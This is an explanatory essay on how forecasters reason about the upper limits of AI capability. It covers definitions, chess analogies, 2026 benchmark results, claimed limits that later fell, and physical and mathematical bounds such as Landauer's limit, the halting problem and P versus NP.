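# How forecasters handle uncertainty about the upper limits of AI capability

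## What is an upper limit on AI capability?

In January 2017, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and business leaders met at Asilomar, in California, and drew up 23 principles, which hundreds of people signed, GeekWire reported. One principle was that, because there was no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Conn (2017) asked several researchers about those limits in *How Smart Can AI Get?* There is still no consensus. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, concludes that nobody can yet reliably forecast how quickly AI will become more capable or how capable it will ultimately become.

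Anyone who forecasts AI has to assume something about the upper limit on its capability, even if they don't mention it. Forecasters who extend a rising trend to 2040 assume that AI won't reach a limit before then, while those who predict that progress will soon level off assume that a limit is near.

### What the limit is a limit on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international panel of experts compiled for policymakers, defines *capabilities* as the tasks that a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. The level of a capability therefore depends on the time, tools and money available. For example, a model that fails a mathematics problem when it must answer immediately may solve it when it can write out its steps. An *upper limit* is the highest level that an AI capability can reach, regardless of what sets that limit.

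*Narrow AI*, such as a chess program, does one kind of task, while *general-purpose AI*, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does many. Forecasters care mostly about *cognitive tasks*, such as analysing data, writing and programming, rather than physical ones. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) separates generality, the range of tasks an agent can solve, from capability, the level of difficulty it reaches on average. A chess program is very capable at its one task but has almost no generality. A claim that "AI will hit a limit" may therefore mean that AI will stop spreading to new tasks, or that it will stop improving at the tasks it already does, and the evidence for the two is different.

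*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means roughly human-level performance on most cognitive tasks, though authors disagree about which human. Genewein and colleagues take the median one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and rejects purely economic tests such as the $100 billion in earnings that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and here the bar moves even more. *A Definition of AGI* follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom and compares the machine with humans in general. Genewein and colleagues compare it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A system could pass Bostrom's test and fail theirs, so two people who give different dates for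 superintelligence may only be using different definitions. (A formal measure of intelligence exists on which both AGI and superintelligence are stretches of one continuous scale.)

### Five kinds of stop, in chess

Perfect play is an *in-principle limit* on chess ability, a limit that physics, logic or mathematics sets and that no design can exceed. Chess is finite, so every position is a win, a loss or a draw with best play on both sides, and no player can do better than that result against a perfect opponent. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how one could find that result by listing every possible game to its end and then working backwards. Programmers have worked backwards in this way for endings with up to seven pieces, including kings, and stored the results in a table. A program that consults the table plays those endings perfectly, so more computing power would not improve its results.

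With more pieces on the board, people reach a *practical limit* long before the in-principle one. A practical limit depends on what people can build with the chips, power, data, money and time they have. Shannon's procedure could in theory solve chess, but he estimated that the game has about 10¹²⁰ possible variations. The seven-piece table first took up 140 terabytes, and nobody has completed the eight-piece table. Practical limits can also change, as when a better format later cut the seven-piece table to 18.4 terabytes.

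No chess engine plays a whole game by Shannon's procedure. Engines look some way ahead and then estimate who stands better, and for decades programmers wrote the rules for that estimate by hand. Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, dropped its handwritten rules in version 16.1 and switched entirely to neural networks, programs that learn the estimate from examples. A *method limit* is the point beyond which one way of building AI stops improving. It is hard to tell whether handwritten rules had reached their limit, because developers drop a method as soon as another does better, possibly well before the old one stops improving. But Stockfish does show that an engine can continue after its developers replace its method. Large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind today's chatbots, are likewise only one method of building AI. Genewein and colleagues treat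 it as an open question whether such networks can reach AGI, and if they cannot, researchers would look for another method.

Then there is the measuring instrument. A *test ceiling* is the highest result that a test can register, and it may lie far below what the system can do. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, which pass from loser to winner after a game. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) used a version of Stockfish with a rating of about 3150, while Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, stood at 2872. Under the Elo formula, a player who leads by D points should score

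1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points, with a draw counting half. The engine should thus have scored about 83 percent against Carlsen. With a lead of 800 points it should score 99 percent, and with a lead of 1,200 points 99.9 percent. Those last 400 points of strength change the result by less than one percentage point, so matches against people can hardly detect them.

Draws limit how large a rating lead can appear in matches between the top chess engines. About 95 percent of their games end in a draw, according to *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026). At that draw rate, the largest possible lead is about 17 points, because a stronger engine that wins all the remaining games scores only 52.5 percent, which the Elo formula converts into that lead.

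Someone who watched only those matches might well report a *plateau*, a period in which measured progress slows or stops, for whatever reason. But Stockfish's developers, who count pairs of games instead of single ones, measured gains of up to 46 Elo points from version 16 to 17, 46 from 17 to 18, and 44 from 18 to 19. These are the developers' own best-case figures, but they show no sign of a slowdown from one release to the next.

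A real plateau can occur without a fundamental limit. Passenger aircraft speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots for reasons that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as practical. The chess engine Stockfish could plateau in the same way. Volunteers lend the project computer time for its tests, and if they stopped, measured progress would slow even though the engine would be no closer to perfect play.

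### Height, timing and effect

People arguing about the limits of AI often conflate how capable it can become, when it will reach a given level, and how much that level will change the world. Two forecasters might both believe that AI can far exceed human performance but disagree about timing. One expects AGI by 2030 because she thinks investment in chips will keep growing, while the other expects it in 2060 because he thinks the money will run out long before then. Similarly, in his comments to Conn, the computer scientist Dan Weld endorsed the Asilomar principle but objected to its hint that superhuman AI was close.

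Forecasters can agree on how high the limit is and when AI will reach it, yet still disagree about the effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Coding assistants, by contrast, spread widely among software developers within one to four years. Two people could therefore expect the same medical program in the same year but quite different hospitals five years later.

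The effect could also be large if capability never rose again. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to a quarter or less each year. At that pace, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This calculation makes the strong assumption that efficiency improves without interruption for a decade, but it assumes no improvement in what the best systems can do. In chess, by contrast, AI is far above human level and the effect has been modest. People still play professionally. They now prepare with engines and make fewer mistakes, which *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* links to a draw rate of up to 65 to 75 percent in elite games.

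### Growth, compute and doubt

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. People tend to notice such growth late. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* discusses an illustration in which a lake is almost empty after 60 years of exponential growth, holds 40 feet of water after 80, and is full five years later. The example also shows the weakness of forecasting from exponential growth, which cannot continue forever in a finite system.

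A *logistic curve* is an S-shaped curve that takes the finite system into account. It starts almost exponentially and levels off at an upper limit, L. If r is the percentage rate at which the quantity x would grow without any limit, its actual rate at each moment is r(1 − x/L). When x is 1 percent of L, it grows at 99 percent of r. At half of L it grows at half of r, and close to L it hardly grows at all. The early part of the curve therefore looks nearly the same whether L is high or does not exist, so a forecaster who has seen only that part has learned little about where the curve will level off.

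Much of the exponential growth that forecasters cite in AI is growth in an input, *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Chess shows the effect of better algorithms. A user who moved from Stockfish 14 to Stockfish 17 could analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, or one *order of magnitude* (a factor of ten) a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of algorithmic efficiency are consistent with rates anywhere between 2 and 6 times a year. Those values give a yearly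 product between 7.5 and 22.5, and after a decade the high estimate would be nearly 60,000 times the low one. It is much less certain how much capability a given amount of effective compute produces.

Study can reduce some of the doubt about upper limits but not all of it. Nobody knows whether perfect play in chess leads to a draw, but enough computation would settle the question. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty epistemic. Study cannot settle who will win next year's game between two equally strong players, even if someone studies both of them for months. AI forecasts contain both kinds of uncertainty. The in-principle limit is a fact, however hard it is to find. The practical limit depends partly on facts about chips and energy, which researchers can investigate, and partly on decisions that investors and governments have not yet made. A third kind, *deep uncertainty*, arises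 when people cannot agree on probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. Forecasts that reach past a change of method come close to deep uncertainty, and Genewein and colleagues call predicting such changes and their impacts nearly impossible.

Forecasters make forecasts anyway, using four main methods. Some fit a trend to past measurements and extend it. One such trend is in the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Some build mathematical models that connect inputs such as effective compute and research effort to later capability. Some ask experts, or people with a good record of prediction, for their probabilities and combine the answers. Others write scenarios. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, wrote four for AI in 2030, ranging from stalled to accelerating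 progress, and considers all of them plausible.

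## Which cognitive tasks can general-purpose AI do, and which claimed limits have fallen?

General-purpose AI can now do at least part of the work in most cognitive tasks that people do at a computer, including some research mathematics, but it does some of them far better than others. The announcement OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for a model released in September 2026, lists the company's own scores for it on several dozen tests. These are some of them:

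| Test | Field | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 95.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% |
| GeneBench Pro | Science and health | 37.1% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each test's writers choose how hard to make it. So Astra may not be worse at biology than at mathematics. But in several fields, test writers can still create tasks that one of the best models fails more often than not.

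Some of these scores have already risen. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) collects the developers' own figures for later models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and 89.3 percent on a revised version of OSWorld, in which a model operates ordinary desktop software. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 53.9 percent on AutomationBench. The newest models are uneven too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

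AI's measured ability in mathematics depends heavily on the choice of test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose problems he considered both significant and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. The Lean requirement makes the test harder than the mathematics alone. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

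In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, with help from the company's Claude model. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code. According to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a survey of the month's AI news, the proof had passed a formal check but human mathematicians had not yet reviewed it. A formal check shows that the code proves the statement written in it. The proof remains unconfirmed because people still have to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

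### How long the hard tests lasted

Epoch AI built FrontierMath Tier 4 after models had mastered school-level mathematics and made older tests obsolete, as Research in Poland (2025) reported. It began with 50 research-level mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, usually a large number or a complicated expression, so guessing rarely works.

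*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the best model scored 6.3 percent on Tier 4 and most leading models scored zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13 percent that autumn. GPT-5.4 Pro later raised the record to 38 percent. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4 percent chance that any model would reach 90 percent by the end of the year. Astra passed 90 percent that September, 14 months after the best score was 6.3 percent.

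The first and last scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June 2026. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see more than half of the Tier 4 problems. If that access helped its models much, they should do better on the problems the company can see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the opposite for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 percent of those problems and 55 percent of the ones Epoch AI had held back, though the difference could be due to chance. Nobody has published the same comparison for Astra.

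ARC-AGI-2 tests a different skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. When the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released the test in March 2025, leading models scored below 10 percent. Eighteen months later, Astra scored 95 percent.

In ARC-AGI-3, players get simple games without instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize compares that number with the median for human players, drawn from a trial with about 500 members of the public. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5 percent, and by July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

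OpenAI prefers a figure of 99.9 percent for the same model. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the harness behind the 99.9 percent figure also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still a large gain, but Sol's low score was partly due to the set-up. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a threefold increase without any change to the model.

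ARC Prize had expected that even when an AI could solve a game, it would continue to need many more actions than a person. With the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither.

### Where the systems still fail

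A program can mark the answers to all three of these tests, but it often can't mark research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, so that no model could have seen the answers. They gave each question to an agent, a model that works through a long task by itself. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

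They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired failing computing environments without help, although most colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. Their judgement was much worse. They thought of hypotheses much like the original authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

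Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work they were grading. They may also have preferred their own answers, which they had spent months on. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures were probably not specific to one model or harness. The group has not yet published results for the models released since.

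OpenAI's account of its own laboratory is more favourable, but it also shows that agents need help. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claims to have built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The company measured this itself, using an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded. It also reports that high-level planning is still a minimal part of the work its researchers give to agents, which fits the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found.

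The evidence on laboratory help is older, from the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and leading language models, and the others could use only the internet. Four people in the group with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 percent). With so few completions, the trial could not have detected a modest benefit on this measure. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences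 and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models may be more useful, but nobody has published a comparable trial of them.

### Why performance is uneven

Training methods explain some of this pattern. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1. The company gave an earlier model many hard problems and trained it to do more of whatever it had done when its answers were right. This works wherever a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics, coding and games, but no program can check a judgment such as whether a research question is worth another week of work.

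That could change if AI systems became reliable enough judges of research to supply the missing training signal. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and found many of the same faults as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

Familiarity with the test material can also raise a model's score. OpenAI gave Astra two tests of whether it could turn software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent on the first, which used older flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39 percent. The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, but the 61-point gap is a good reason to be careful with any perfect score on old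 material.

### Claimed limits and what their fall proves

People have claimed that there are things machines could never do since before computers existed. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, could not originate anything. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence and would not be only a chess player. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion. Hofstadter's limit fell because chess needed less general intelligence than he had thought.

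Around 2021, Carlini himself was fairly sure that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. His later essay explains why he stopped trusting such judgements. Physics shows why nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers or better balloons, but Carlini argues that no comparable law is known for language models. The models have kept exceeding the limits people proposed for them.

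He gives several examples. Critics said that language models could not learn from a few examples, and then OpenAI's o3 solved puzzles from the first ARC-AGI test with fewer than four examples each. They said that a model could not surpass its training data, but models trained only on weak players' chess games played better than any of those players. They also said that a model cannot solve problems with many steps because it does a fixed amount of computation for each word, but it can solve them by writing out the steps and using each one to produce the next.

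A modern form of Lovelace's claim is that language models cannot produce new knowledge. In March 2025, this seemed to Carlini to be perhaps the last barrier, and the hardest to state precisely. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics. Astra solved Erdős problems that were still open. A critic can reply that such proofs combine known ideas, but Carlini observes that most new human work does too.

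It is tempting to conclude that the next claimed limit will fall too. Suppose that every claimed limit has the same unknown chance of falling, and that before looking at the record we consider every value of that chance equally likely. After n limits have fallen without exception, the probability that the next m will all fall is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After ten claimed limits have fallen, the next has a 92 percent chance of falling. The chance that the next ten all fall is only 52 percent, and for the next hundred it is about 10 percent. So even on these generous assumptions, a perfect record is poor evidence that there is no upper limit, though it is good evidence about the next claimed limit.

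The assumptions are generous because claimed limits don't resemble draws from one pool. Test authors choose tasks that current models fail but that look solvable, then write harder ones when models pass. ARC Prize describes its own series this way. Suppose we could rank all tasks by difficulty, AI's upper limit were 100, and authors set tests at 10, 20, 30 and so on. AI would pass every test up to 90, just as it would if the limit were 100,000. Passing a test shows that the upper limit is at least that high, but not how much higher it is.

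The record is also selective, because claimed limits that fall make news and people easily forget those that still stand. Optimists have predicted poorly too. Carlini quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who in the 1970s expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years.

A fallen limit is more informative when the person who proposed it gave a reason. Suppose someone claims that models cannot solve long problems because they do a fixed amount of computation per word. A model that solves long problems would then refute the reason as well as the prediction. We learn little when someone predicts, without giving a reason, that no model will pass some test next year, and one does. Tests that were not fitted to the weaknesses of current models are informative too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collects open problems chosen because they matter to mathematicians,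 without trying to make them hard for AI in particular. Progress on these problems is better evidence of how much mathematics AI can do than another record on a test designed to be hard for it.

A real limit on today's models may also not apply to later ones. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) examined the easier tiers of FrontierMath. GPT-5 solved 29 percent of the problems in one run and 46 percent at least once in 32 runs, and each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Across all recorded runs of every model, 57 percent of the problems had been solved at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that the total would stay below 70 percent even with unlimited runs. This careful estimate of an upper limit applies only to the models that existed that month.

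Carlini still expects something to stop the exponential growth of language models, though he admits that he has no evidence for this and doesn't know what it will be. His example of a plateau is the American space programme. NASA's share of federal spending grew about fortyfold in seven years, then halved within another five, and when he wrote his essay nobody had returned to the moon for five decades. The programme had met a practical limit, as the speed of passenger aircraft had, and the barriers broken in the 1960s would not have helped anyone predict it.

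### Do language models have a method limit?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are the best-known critics of language models. Both believe that machines could become much more intelligent, but they think large language models alone will not be enough.

One of LeCun's arguments is that the longer a language model's answer is, the more likely it is to go wrong. The model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time, and each token influences the ones that follow. If every token has a probability e of making the answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is one in a thousand, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 90 percent of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens 37 percent of the time. At 10,000 tokens, fewer than one answer in 20,000 is correct.

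LeCun's formula assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake, but current models often can. One of the two agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues got a result that seemed to overturn its main finding, checked the statistics and found an error. Epoch AI allows models up to a million tokens on each FrontierMath problem, a length at which the formula would predict almost certain failure unless fatal errors were extremely rare. But neither agent in the Kirgis study could recover from a bad plan. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. The formula is wrong about slips in a calculation, but a similar worry remains for long projects in which nothing reveals the mistake.

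LeCun also argues that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world, most of which a child learns by watching and touching things. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. Hong and colleagues report some support for this from the laboratory trial, where even the novices who had language models named YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, ARC Prize found that Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and wrote them down in a compact notation of its own. Those rules are a model of a world, although the world of a game is very small and orderly.

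Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks work well on problems similar to their training examples and unreliably on others. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall, and he recommends combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Astra's drop from 100 to 39 percent on new software flaws is the sort of result he would expect. Its proofs of open problems are harder for him to explain, since nobody had found those proofs before.

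He replies that the strongest systems are no longer pure language models. They run code, search and use proof checkers such as Lean, all of which work by explicit rules, and he counts such systems as evidence for his own approach. His reply has some merit, although Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 without a tool for running code. It also makes the dispute partly about what counts as a language model. If a language model with a code interpreter still counts as one, the method has passed several of its supposed limits. If it is a hybrid, developers have already begun to replace the method, as Stockfish's developers did when they gave up handwritten rules.

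Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name in advance a task that would change their mind if AI completed it. Open-ended research is a good candidate, because Kirgis and colleagues can repeat their test with new unpublished papers whenever stronger models appear. If language models begin to satisfy the original authors, LeCun and Marcus will lose some of their best remaining evidence. Their case will grow stronger if the authors keep rejecting the models' work for years while scores on automatically marked tests rise.

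## What do physics and mathematics rule out?

Every AI system must obey physics and mathematics, so AI has limits in principle. Genewein and colleagues list the main ones without giving figures. Adding figures shows that the physical limits are far above anything brains or computers do today. The mathematical limits are closer, but most concern solving every case of a problem, and an AI system can be very capable without doing that.

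### How much can a computer compute?

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. Light travels ten centimetres in one cycle of a three-gigahertz processor, so the parts of a large computer cannot all share every result immediately. A signal following the Earth's surface to the opposite side takes at least 67 milliseconds. These delays limit how closely distant machines can work together, but signals in a computer can still travel far faster than signals in the brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cover 15 centimetres, about the length of a brain, while light travels 450 kilometres in the same time.

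Energy sets another limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out that a computer that erases one bit of information must give off at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, slightly above room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at that temperature.

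Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), judged that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. If each operation erased one bit, Landauer's limit would allow 7 million times Carlsmith's figure on 20 watts. One bit is optimistic, because an operation on an ordinary chip passes through thousands of logic gates. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the limit would still allow 7,000 times his figure. Carlsmith's estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 100 either way, and at the high end of his range, the limit would allow 70 times the required computation if each operation erased 1,000 bits.

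Today's chips are far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second but draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. Each operation uses enough energy to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. Chip designers will probably reach practical limits well before this one.

Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation in reversible steps, without erasing information. Nobody has built a reversible computer that could replace an ordinary one, but one is physically possible. And an AI system can use more power than the brain's 20 watts. A data centre that draws a gigawatt has enough power for 50 million times as many erasures as a brain.

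Two further limits depend on mass and size. Hans Bremermann calculated in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Jacob Bekenstein showed in 1981 that a region of a given size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. For one kilogram in a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, the maximum is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. No known technology comes close to either figure.

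Even so, Bremermann's limit rules out some procedures. Shannon's method for solving chess would list about 10¹²⁰ variations, but a computer with the mass of the Earth, working at Bremermann's rate since the Big Bang, would have processed fewer than 10⁹³ bits. No computer will ever solve chess by listing every game. However, Shannon also estimated that chess has only about 10⁴³ positions, and a program can work backwards through positions instead of listing games, as programs already do for endings. Bremermann's limit leaves open whether this second method could solve chess.

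### Questions that no program can answer

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This prediction task is called the *halting problem*. To see why no program can solve it, suppose that one does and call it H. We could use H to write a second program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

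Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent, could be listed by a computer, and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some true statements about numbers can't be proved from it. Adding one of those statements as a new axiom makes that statement provable, but the larger set still leaves other true statements without a proof.

Both theorems leave particular questions open. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which five-state Turing machines, a family of nearly 17 trillion very simple programs, stop when they start from a blank tape. Researchers have also constructed a machine with fewer than 750 states that runs forever if the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, although those axioms cannot prove that it does. Nobody knows at what point between five and 750 states the axioms can no longer be used to settle every case.

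As far as anyone knows, these theorems restrict human mathematicians as much as machines. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees and has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate, in which case a brain might do something that no AI running on a computer could. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge his view but adopt the widely accepted conjecture that a computer can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources.

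### Problems that take too long

Many problems are solvable by computer in principle but might take far too long to solve. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of finding the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, where the number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. Computer scientists classify such problems by how quickly the work grows as the input gets longer. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" answer in polynomial time. Whether a round trip shorter than a given length exists is an NP problem, because a computer can quickly add up the distances along a proposed route.

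If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no AI will ever have a polynomial-time method that solves every case of the hardest NP problems. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. At recent rates, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade, which would let this method handle only 33 more variables.

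Until October 2026 many researchers assumed something stronger than P ≠ NP. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, from 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Then OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-generated algorithms whose running time is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The exponent now grows more slowly than n, so the hypothesis is false, but the improvement is extremely gradual. With base-2 logarithms and the constant hidden by the O set to one, the factor that multiplies n falls from 1.05 at a thousand variables to 0.97 at a million. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates, in a simplified model, that one family of such algorithms brings no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with more than 1,800 digits.

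The refutation shows that a limit based on an unproved hypothesis can fail after 27 years, even when experts have built a large literature on it. But Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many of the results in that literature survive, with a tiny loss in the exponent, under an older and weaker hypothesis from 1990. The new algorithm does little for other NP problems. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that it brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating a route problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

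AI has also helped prove a limit on computation. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. The proofs show that, under the conjecture's standard conditions, no family of formulas or circuits built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with only polynomially many operations. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, and that the new proofs raised it to 96.

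A proof about P and NP might matter less for AI's practical abilities than it seems. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, point out that even a proof that P equals NP might not yield a usably fast method. If P and NP differ, good answers may still be easy to find in most cases. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through the Swedish places with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a difference of less than a hundredth of one percent. Proving that his route was the best, which someone who only wanted to travel efficiently didn't need, took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

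### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

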